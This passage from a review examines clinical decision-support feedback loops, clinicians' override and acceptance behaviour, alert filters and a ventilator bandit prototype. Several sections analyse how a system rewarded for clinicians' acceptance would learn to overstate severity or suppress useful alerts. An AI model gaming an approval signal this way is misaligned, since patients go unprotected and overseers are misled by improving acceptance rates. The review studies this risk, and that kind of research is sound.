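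Vaid and colleagues criticize earlier simulations of feedback loops for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. Their own results suggest that a model can damage its data even if clinicians seldom act on it, and that more useful models do more damage. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) similarly concludes from theory that if a risk score prompts interventions, a replacement fitted naively to the resulting data will be miscalibrated, meaning its predicted risks won't match the real ones.

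Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose care a prediction had influenced, and tried adding a marker to their records. Neither method fully restored performance, and models tended to rely too heavily on the marker. Both methods also require a record of which predictions clinicians acted on. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues recommended keeping such records and simulating each model's updating strategy at every hospital that plans to use it.

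### Accuracy can improve while patients do worse

A model can also take its own prediction as an input to account for that prediction's effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports that this can dramatically improve accuracy, in tests including a breast cancer dataset. But accuracy after deployment is a poor measure of whether a model helps patients.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat all of these patients decides to treat only those with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond best to it.

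As an invented example, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors, and 40% of them survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumors, 70% survive either way. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, which lowers overall survival from 55% to 45%. It also raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

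The reverse can happen when clinicians give extra treatment to high-risk patients. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a change in AUC can therefore mean either benefit or harm. To tell which, one has to know whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and whether it now treats the patients with the best or the worst prospects. They also prove that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes. These results cover a simplified setting with two groups of patients and one treatment.

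Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study such effects more generally. In their worst case, the people in the model's data respond to its predictions by fulfilling them, while the wider population responds by acting against them, so the model looks accurate on the data its developers check. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

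### Simulations that include clinicians' responses

No simulation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use clinicians' responses as the reward and then track patient outcomes. Singh and colleagues found no earlier work that used overrides to train a reward model. Several recent simulations include part of what such a simulation would need.

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists who confirm, change or defer an AI system's assessment of depression and post-traumatic stress. It generated 480,000 simulated decisions from 276 real interviews. Adding a confirmation step to the screen raised acceptance by 23% but did not improve the assessments. The size of this effect depends on the rules for the simulated psychologists, which turn a weakly held override into an acceptance.

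The AI system in SimClinician doesn't learn from these responses, and it would be risky to let it. Under the simulation's rules, the psychologists' tendency to confirm an assessment depends on how severe it is, not on whether it is correct, and they confirm the most severe assessments almost every time. A bandit rewarded for acceptance would therefore learn to overstate severity.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* simulates a health-app bandit that learns from users' responses. The bandit's reward is 1 if the participant opens the app, and the paper measures regret in app openings too. A simulation of preference drift would also need to measure the patient's outcome and withhold it from the algorithm.

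Other simulations leave clinicians' approval out of the reward. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, reward their system for the estimated effect of treatment on a simulated patient and consult experts only when the system is uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses rewards that its designers chose and doesn't model disagreement among clinicians. It does point out that average performance can appear to improve while rare, serious cases get worse, a danger that also applies to learning from acceptance.

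In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), real physicians edited hospital discharge summaries written by successive versions of a model retrained on its own output. They kept 59% of the text from the first version, which was trained on real summaries, and much less from later ones. Their edits revealed the deterioration because they could compare each summary with what they knew about the patient. By contrast, a doctor who accepts a treatment can't yet compare it with the result.

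### What carries over to accept-and-reject learning

The three kinds of loop differ in what the system learns from and in what happens when clinicians are skeptical.

| | Self-fulfilling false alarm | Self-defeating correct warning | Learning from acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns from | Recorded outcomes | Recorded outcomes | Clinicians' responses |
| Effect of its advice on the data | Makes a wrong prediction come true | Makes a correct prediction look wrong | Determines which options get any response |
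| If a clinician doesn't follow the advice | The patient gets treatment and the record stays correct | The record stays correct, but the patient may die | The system receives an override and learns from it |
| Likely error after updates | More false alarms | Danger signs look less serious | Less of the advice that clinicians dislike |

In all three, more data doesn't help if the system's influence has distorted it, and a measure calculated from the same data can look good throughout. For a bandit that learns from acceptance, that measure is the acceptance rate. The findings on recent data probably apply to bandits too. Basic Thompson sampling counts every past response, so a brief change in clinicians' habits has a limited effect. A version that discounts old responses to keep up with changing practice would be more affected, like a model refitted only to the past year's data.

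The finding about trust in the simulations by Adam and colleagues doesn't carry over to accept-and-reject learning. In the simulations, a skeptical clinician protects the model because her patient's outcome remains uncorrupted. In accept-and-reject learning, the model trains on her rejections, even when the advice was good. The simulated levels of trust are also assumptions, and measuring how readily real clinicians follow a machine (automation bias) requires studies of people.

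The most successful repair, dropping all predicted deaths, still left the mortality model with most of its patients. This repair is also of little use to a bandit, which would have nothing left to learn from if it dropped every response its advice had influenced. Adam and colleagues suggest a more practical alternative for prediction models, which is to record clinicians' opinions before and after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients. A bandit's data lack the earlier opinion, because an acceptance shows only what the clinician thought after seeing the advice.

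The simulations also leave out suppression. Their models make a prediction for every patient and are eventually given every outcome, whereas a bandit gets no response to advice it has stopped giving. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer parallel, a hypothetical rule that denies patients a form of life support if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they are denied the treatment and die. After retraining, the model puts their chance at zero. If the treatment later improves, the hospital won't find out, because nobody in this group receives it.

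Rewarding a bandit for patients' outcomes would avoid one of these problems. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient survives, the warning looks like an error in a prediction model's training data, but it would earn this bandit a reward. A bandit rewarded for clinicians' acceptance could still have the problem. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose trust in a model whose predictions seldom come true, even if the reason is that clinicians acted on them. They might then override more of the bandit's warnings, and it would learn to give fewer.

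## What studies of clinicians say an override or acceptance means

The simulations of feedback loops had to assume how clinicians respond to advice. Studies of real clinicians give some idea of how often an override is a mistake and how often an acceptance reflects agreement. Most research on overrides concerns drug alerts, while most experiments on acceptance concern diagnosis. None of the systems studied learned from clinicians' responses, so these studies can test how reliable the responses are as a signal but can't show preference drift.

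### How often overrides are appropriate

Researchers usually call an override appropriate if reviewers who check the patient's records conclude that the clinician had a good clinical reason for it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies and gives these ranges:

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
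|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| All types | 46.2–96.2% | 29.4–100% |

The review's list of individual studies doesn't always match these ranges. In that list, the lowest share of appropriate overrides is 83% for allergy alerts and 12% for kidney alerts, and the highest share for interaction alerts is 84%. Both sets of figures vary greatly between hospitals.

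A high override rate doesn't show that an alert is useless. In one intensive-care study in the review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. In an outpatient study, clinicians overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. According to *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, two thirds of the 300 overrides in the outpatient sample came from frequent overriders, which may have lowered the share judged appropriate. The reviewers did not know any individual clinician's override rate.

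With the rewards from the earlier allergy example (1 for a heeded warning, −1 for a dismissed one, 0 for no warning), showing the kidney alert would give a bandit an average reward of −0.94 in intensive care and −0.56 in the outpatient clinics. The bandit would learn not to show the alert in either setting, although most of the outpatient overrides that reviewers examined were mistakes.

Patients also fare worse after inappropriate overrides. In the intensive-care study, possible or definite adverse drug events (injuries from a drug) followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Only five of the 23 studies looked for such injuries, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. Because the studies were observational, some of the injured patients may have been at higher risk for other reasons. Still, the difference suggests that reviewers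 can identify the dangerous overrides, a distinction that is lost when a bandit scores every override as −1.

### How reviewers decide

The share of overrides judged appropriate depends on what the reviewers check. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug-interaction alerts at 36 US primary-care practices that had already removed many false alarms. The researchers randomly selected 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

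A panel of doctors and pharmacists marked an override as inappropriate if the two drugs together posed a serious risk, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. This left 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) as appropriate. A pharmacist then read the patients' charts to check whether the clinicians had done what they promised when they overrode the alert. In 121 cases, the clinician had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended", but only 43 of these patients were monitored. Across all the stated reasons, clinicians followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of all 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed by the promised action. These figures describe the most frequent overriders, not the average clinician.

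Clinicians can also be right to override an alert that works as designed. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95.2% of them. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overridden alerts and judged that about 80% had followed their own rules and that clinicians were right to override about 80%. So at least 183 of the 307 alerts worked correctly but were still rightly overridden. Learning from overrides could do some good here by removing alerts that are technically correct but don't help.

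The pharmacists sampled rare types of alert about as heavily as common ones, so the 80% figure doesn't describe the hospitals' overrides as a whole. In a smaller random pilot sample, they judged 59% of 92 overrides appropriate. Allergy alerts had the lowest share of appropriate overrides in the main sample (39 of 74), but a high share in most of the studies in the review. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's figures to decide which overrides its software should learn from.

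### Overriding out of habit

Clinicians at a large hospital in Alabama overrode drug-allergy alerts almost as often when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) as when it was not (98.9%). Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report these rates in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, which analyzed all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers there received in 2023. A bandit would need thousands of responses to detect a difference this small, and withholding the alert would still earn the higher reward in both cases.

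Many of these overrides were probably safe. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the allergy record, rather than a related one. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could safely suppress many alerts for drugs that patients have already tolerated.

However, clinicians overrode 98.8% of alerts even when there was no record that the patient had ever received the drug, so the overrides alone don't show that anyone checked. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may dismiss most alerts automatically. If so, the medical record is a better guide than clinicians' responses to which alerts are unnecessary.

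#### Repetition and the number of alerts

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they can sort through. The other is desensitization, in which they gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The data covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years, and included about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts.

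The results for reminders mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

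Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization when they followed six new reminders over time, but they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Whether clinicians become desensitized may therefore depend on the alert.

These associations come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment. But if the link is causal, one more reminder per visit would lower the typical acceptance rate from 19% to about 14%. An ordinary bandit assumes that the reward for a recommendation depends only on the recommendation and the context. Here the reward would also depend on how many other reminders the clinician received, so a useful recommendation could look bad because the system introduced it alongside several others.

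A doctor who decides once that a patient can safely take a drug may have to dismiss the same alert every time she renews the prescription. A bandit that treats these responses as independent will count one decision many times. In Alabama, patients whose records triggered allergy alerts averaged 11 alerts each in one year.

#### Differences between alerts and clinicians

Clinicians were more selective in a Korean emergency department where alerts appeared as a line of text in the order form instead of interrupting the doctor. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors there overrode 64% of alerts overall, but only 52% of allergy alerts. They overrode 57% of alerts about the most severely ill patients and 69% of those about the least ill. This is some evidence that doctors' responses can reflect risk. However,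 Yoo and colleagues mostly counted an alert as overridden if the doctor completed the order without the relevant change, so the figures include any alerts doctors never noticed.

It is unclear whether senior clinicians' responses deserve more weight. In the Korean department, residents overrode 64% of alerts and faculty members 56%. Slight and colleagues found that staff physicians, who were more experienced, were less likely to do what they had promised after an override. Their figures imply that staff physicians followed through on 47% of appropriate overrides and other clinicians on 75%.

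Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. In the illustrative figures that Singh and colleagues use to infer capability, by contrast, nurse practitioners override more advice than doctors. The nurse practitioners could have accepted more drug alerts because they were more careful or because they were more deferential, and we can't tell which from acceptance rates.

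### When the alert is at fault

Some overrides reveal a problem that software engineers can fix. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for such problems at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. They excluded alerts about drug interactions and allergies. In the first six months of 2023, 11 of about 1,500 different pop-up alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

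A panel of experts then discussed why clinicians kept overriding the worst offenders:

- **Bad timing.** A reminder to check a new patient's home medications appeared about 303,000 times, and clinicians overrode it 99% of the time. It appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part of the work.
- **A faulty trigger.** Nurses overrode 98% of alerts about suicidal thoughts. The alert responded to diagnoses such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list, rather than to the reason for admission.
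- **Regulation.** Four of the eight most persistent alerts existed to meet regulatory or documentation requirements.

Another alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, suddenly became much more common in April 2023, just after the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error or recent change in the alert's programming.

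A bandit that can only show or hide these alerts would learn to hide most of them. Hiding them would relieve the staff but would not fix the medication reminder's timing or repair the suicide alert. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describe quickly dismissing alerts that come at a bad time, such as when they open a patient's chart. Such a dismissal is weak evidence of whether the advice would be useful an hour later.

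Clinicians' written comments can identify a fault in an alert that the override alone would not reveal. At one US health system, a clinician overrode a warning that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, and commented that the patient had already received one. Staff discovered that the alert's list of beta blockers omitted a common one, carvedilol. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

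Clinicians rarely give useful explanations for overrides. In the Saudi hospitals, they selected no reason for 38% of overrides and the uninformative "physician approved override" for another 43%. They typed a comment for only about 0.3%, and two thirds of these comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Singh and colleagues want to use stated reasons to infer which of five causes led to an override, but in systems like these the reasons would often be missing or false.

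### Accepting wrong advice

Acceptance is unreliable too, because clinicians may follow a machine's advice without enough independent judgement, a tendency called automation bias. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers insert errors into the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

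The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three flawed cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The model is now old, but the researchers chose the errors, so the trial mainly tests how well doctors notice mistakes.

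The way a system presents its advice can change how doctors use it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 doctors trained in using AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), although both groups received the same recommendations. If a hospital added such a rating, its acceptance rates could change, and a bandit's estimate of the advice's value might change with them even if the advice stayed the same.

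Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

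Doctors can fail to use good advice, as well as trust bad advice too much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

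Results from written cases may not carry over to real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in actual care, in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could not reliably distinguish these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors without it, which is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

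### Four ways to respond to advice

Treatment advice often has several parts, and clinicians may not simply accept or reject it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they chose treatments for four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For three of the patients, each clinician also saw an AI model's advice on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers chose cases where the model disagreed with common practice.

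| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did | Why a record of "accept" or "reject" could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made their own decision every time | Any agreement with the advice was a coincidence |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and changed, rejected or delayed others | The record would hide which parts they agreed with |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all | They mainly followed it when they were unsure |
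| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time | They might have accepted other advice just as readily |

Clinicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in about 42% of decisions when they saw the advice, and in 33% when they did not. If these rates are accurate, nearly four in five of the apparent acceptances would have happened without the advice. The study was too small to establish that the advice changed the rate of agreement.

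Delays are especially easy to mistake for disagreement. One clinician had no real objection to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A system that recorded the response immediately would count this as a rejection, even if the clinician later gave the drug.

Some participants' comments support the worry that clinicians reject advice because it is unfamiliar. Eight participants expected the AI to follow the standard guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. One objected to a recommendation by saying, "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Sivaraman and colleagues point out that nobody could know whether the AI's advice was better for that patient, though some evidence favors giving vasopressors early. Another participant suggested that developers could win clinicians' trust by showing that the AI agreed with 95% of their own past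 decisions. A bandit that learns from acceptance would move toward that kind of agreement.

Acceptance could also mean the clinician didn't think the choice mattered much. Participants who negotiated were more willing to accept unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable, and one of them called the decision a coin toss. If this is common, a bandit will get some of its most favorable feedback from cases in which clinicians have the weakest opinions.

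### How often a learner would be misled

Suppose clinicians override 90 of every 100 alerts and 80% of those overrides are appropriate, which are round numbers in line with several of the hospital studies. Then 72 overrides are appropriate and 18 are mistakes, so a system that treats every override as proof of a useless alert is wrong for one override in five.

Among these 100 alerts, clinicians would have dismissed 18 of the 28 that deserved action, even if all ten acceptances were correct. Nearly two thirds of the feedback on useful alerts would therefore be negative.

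There is no comparable figure for acceptances, because the reviewers in these studies examined only overrides. It can't be calculated from the experiments either, since the share of acceptances that are mistaken depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose clinicians accept 80% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice. If 30% of the advice is wrong, as in the later mammograms, 21% of acceptances are mistaken. If 2% is wrong, about 1% are. But a bandit compares recommendations with one another, so even when few acceptances are mistaken overall, one persuasive recommendation that is always wrong can still be accepted 50% of the time. It would then rank far above a correct allergy warning that clinicians almost always dismiss.

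Reviewers judge overrides by guidelines, charts and accepted practice, so they may approve an override that reflects a habit shared by the whole profession. Only patients' outcomes could reveal such a mistake, and most of the studies of overrides didn't measure them.

It is also unclear whether clinicians accept a treatment more readily after using it often, as the model of Faw and colleagues requires. To find out, researchers would have to track the same clinicians' responses to the same recommendation as they gained experience with it. Ancker and colleagues came closest with six new reminders, but they were looking for a decline in acceptance, and acting on a reminder about vaccines or screening takes little of the skill or confidence that a new treatment can require.

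## Clinical systems trained on clinicians' responses

Some clinical software learns from the kind of responses these studies examined. The simplest examples are alert filters, which hide an alert if they predict that the clinician will probably dismiss it. Filters fit a model to a log of past alerts and don't explore, so they aren't bandits, but they raise the same question of whether a clinician's response is a good measure of an alert's value. The ventilator prototype mentioned earlier uses a contextual bandit to learn individual clinicians' preferences.

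### Alert filters

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, describe a filter that ran in a large academic hospital system in New York. An alert in a side tab of the medical record told primary-care clinicians that a patient was eligible for a shingles vaccine. They could order the vaccine there, postpone or override the alert, or ignore it. They responded in some way to 16% of alerts and ordered the vaccine after 5%.

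The filter learned to predict whether a clinician would respond to the alert or order the vaccine, so even an override counted in the alert's favor. The most important input was the clinician's history of responses, since some clinicians never responded and others responded to as many as 92% of alerts. Every day, the system retrained the model on the latest data and set a new threshold intended to hide the lower-scoring half of the next day's alerts. In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 alerts in the lower-scoring half.

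The hospital then switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. With the filter on, clinicians saw 3,541 alerts a week instead of 6,124, and vaccine orders hardly changed (326 a week against 331). But with only three weeks in each condition, the reported averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from about 44 fewer orders a week to 34 more, so the filter could have reduced orders by more than a tenth.

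Alternating the weeks could also hide a slower effect of the filter. A patient whose doctor missed a reminder while the filter was on might come back the next week, when it was off. If the filter ran permanently, doctors who had always ignored the alert would seldom see it again, even when their patients needed the vaccine.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden alerts. Daily retraining makes this gap more serious, because if the log counts hidden alerts as alerts that got no response, they become evidence for hiding similar ones the next day. The system still collected some new responses, because it never hid alerts at a patient's first primary-care visit and didn't filter walk-in visits during the pilot.

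#### Predicting acceptance and rejection

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, came closer to learning from accept and reject decisions. They studied alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital that check a prescribed drug against the patient's diagnosis. They trained models on 6,453 prescriptions to predict whether the physician would accept or reject the alert. The inputs included the drug, the diagnosis, and the identities of the physician and department, but no laboratory results or rating of how serious the possible harm was.

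The best model correctly identified 87% of the alerts that physicians had accepted. A filter based on it would have silenced the other 13% of accepted alerts, and these would have made up about 18 of every 100 alerts it silenced. Poly and colleagues propose that when the software predicts a rejection, it either stay silent or show a notice that doesn't interrupt the physician. It would also email each physician a weekly report of all the alerts, which could help with later prescriptions but might come too late for the patient whose prescription triggered the alert.

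The researchers did not deploy the model or check whether the rejected alerts had been correct. They concluded that acceptance depends heavily on the individual physician, however accurate the alerts are. This finding supports the filter but also counts against it, because two patients with the same diagnosis and drug could get different protection if one's doctor tends to accept such warnings and the other's doesn't.

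#### Turning predictions into rules that people can review

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, used predictions to suggest changes to alerts instead of hiding alerts automatically. Their data covered almost three million alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2019 and 2020, of which clinicians accepted 12.3%. An alert counted as accepted only if the clinician acted on it, so clicking "accept" and then doing nothing counted as a rejection.

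The researchers trained models to predict whether clinicians would accept a warning, then extracted simple rules from the models. One rule was that clinicians seldom accepted a warning about giving certain painkillers in pregnancy if the patient was on the postpartum ward. The obvious change was to turn the warning off there, since these patients had already given birth, and the hospital had done so in August 2020.

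The method produced 1,727 suggestions that passed statistical tests. Liu and colleagues classed 96 of them as helpful, either because the hospital had already made a similar change or because staff judged them clinically correct. Together, these 96 would have removed 9.3% of all alerts. More than 90% of that reduction would have come from two alerts, one reminding staff to record that a patient had arrived in bed and the other about incomplete lists of patients' home medications. The hospital's own reviewers had missed 22% of the helpful suggestions, so the responses added useful information to their reviews.

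Other suggestions would have been dangerous to follow. One was to turn off a critical alert about suicidal thoughts for clinicians logged in to a psychiatric consultation department, because they seldom accepted it. A reviewer rejected this suggestion, explaining that the login department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate and that these clinicians might need retraining. Another was to turn off a reminder to record children's weights at a hospital that mainly treats adults. Here, too, a reviewer thought that staff might need more training.

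An automatic filter could have learned the same patterns and hidden both alerts. Statistical tests could not distinguish these suggestions from the one about the postpartum ward, because clinicians seldom accepted the alert in any of these situations. Telling them apart took someone who knew why the alert existed. Human review may become easier to skip if vendors of medical records adopt Liu and colleagues' proposal to let users accept such suggestions directly and have the software change the alert. They note that Epic, a widely used records system, already has a tool that suggests changes based on one feature at a time.

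#### What the filters measured

Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier filter of their own for medication alerts, which they tested only on past data.

| Project | What the model predicted | Alerts removed | Check for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Any response to the alert, or a vaccine order | 44% of potential alerts, in live use | Number of vaccine orders |
| Poly and colleagues | Acceptance or rejection | None, test on past data | None |
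| Liu and colleagues, earlier filter | Acceptance or rejection | 54%, in a test on past data | Number of accepted alerts it would have hidden |
| Liu and colleagues, suggested rules | Whether the clinician acted on the alert | 9.3% could go, after human review | Staff judged the rules, but patient outcomes are unknown |

The number of accepted alerts that a filter would hide is a reasonable measure of its immediate harm, because hiding an alert that a clinician was certain to dismiss changes nothing for that patient. The earlier filter did very well by this measure, since clinicians had accepted only 430 of the 294,871 alerts it would have hidden. Hiding the rest might make clinicians more attentive to the remaining alerts, if the link that Ancker and colleagues found between the number of reminders and acceptance is causal.

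But this measure ignores mistakes that clinicians were already making. If one in five of the overrides was a mistake, the round figure used earlier, about 59,000 of the hidden alerts warranted action. Showing them again might not have helped those patients, but the hospital could have used the log of overrides to redesign the alerts or train its staff, as the reviewers at Vanderbilt suggested. When a filter hides the alerts, these overrides no longer appear in the log, and the hospital's override rate improves.

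*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) accordingly advises managers to monitor safety after an alert and clinicians' reasons for overriding it, rather than rely on the override rate. Little such evidence exists so far. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024), a review of hospital research, found only two studies that had put such alerts into practice and none that had validated a model at another institution. Alruwaili and colleagues call for randomized trials at several sites, with injuries from drugs as the main outcome.

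### A bandit that learns how clinicians adjust ventilators

Algorithms that keep learning during use have already run in health trials. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2026) describes two such trials, one to improve tooth-brushing and one to reduce cannabis use among young adults. In both, the algorithm decided whether to send the participant a prompt, so no clinician accepted or rejected its choices.

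The ventilator prototype that Li and colleagues presented in May 2026 learns from clinicians' decisions. Ventilator settings need frequent adjustment as a patient's lungs, circulation and level of sedation change. Clinicians can change the mode, oxygen concentration, breathing rate and several pressures. Two clinicians may reasonably treat the same patient differently, and the prototype tries to adapt to each clinician.

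#### One adjustment cycle

The system consists of several modules built on language models, together with some fixed rules. A cycle goes as follows:

1. The modules read the patient's measurements, the current settings and, if available, the ventilator's pressure and flow curves. They list any abnormalities and set goals for the current phase of treatment.
2. Another module decides whether to adjust the settings or leave them alone. It leaves them alone if they are acceptable or if the evidence is too weak to justify a change.
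3. If it decides on an adjustment, further modules choose what to prioritize, consider a change of mode and propose a few new settings.
4. Fixed rules check that the proposal is safe and compatible with the machine and its mode. The bandit cannot change these rules, although it can influence the choice among settings that pass.
5. The clinician accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, the system records her reason and the settings she objected to. It then goes back to the stage that caused the problem and makes a new proposal.
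6. Once she accepts a proposal, the system writes a summary and updates its record of her preferences.

There is only one update per cycle, however many proposals the clinician rejects, which avoids counting one judgement several times.

Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a patient whose oxygen levels were stable but whose pressure and flow curves suggested air was flowing in too slowly and might be getting trapped in the lungs. The system kept the ventilator mode and proposed a few changes. The clinician rejected the first proposal because of "local feasibility constraints" and accepted the second.

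Under Singh and colleagues' proposed classification, such a rejection comes from workflow or local rules and should not affect the system's model of good treatment. But in this example, the system then uses the accepted settings to update its model of the clinician's personal preferences. Unless the update takes her reason into account, the system could treat a hospital limitation as her personal preference and carry it over to patients or wards where the limitation doesn't apply.

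#### Twelve preferences

The bandit has twelve arms, each of which represents a long-term preference that a clinician might have:

- changing the ventilator's mode, or staying within the current one
- making small, cautious changes, or moving assertively toward a target
- giving priority to oxygenation, to ventilation and acid–base balance, to protecting the lungs, to circulation, to comfort and synchrony with the machine, or to weaning the patient off it
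- adjusting one key setting first
- waiting when there isn't enough information

These arms describe the clinician instead of the possible recommendations. The system passes its current description of the clinician to the modules that rank the possible settings.

Li and colleagues say each update uses the patient's condition, the accepted settings, the full exchange of proposals and responses, and a "preference signal" that a module extracts when the cycle ends. They don't give the update formula, define the reward or describe any exploration. So, unlike in the example with treatments A and B, readers can't work out which preferences the bandit would settle on or how quickly.

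The missing formula matters because accepted settings reflect the patients as well as the clinician. Suppose a clinician treats ten patients in a row who urgently need more oxygen. She accepts changes that raise their oxygen levels, and the system may learn that she generally prioritizes oxygenation. Her next patient may have fragile lungs and need lung protection put ahead of oxygenation. A good contextual bandit could separate the patients' needs from the clinician's preferences because it takes each patient's condition as input, but whether this one does depends on the update.

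Because the preferences are the clinician's, a change of shift can also change the advice about a patient, including how much weight it gives to protecting the lungs.

#### Replay and expert ratings

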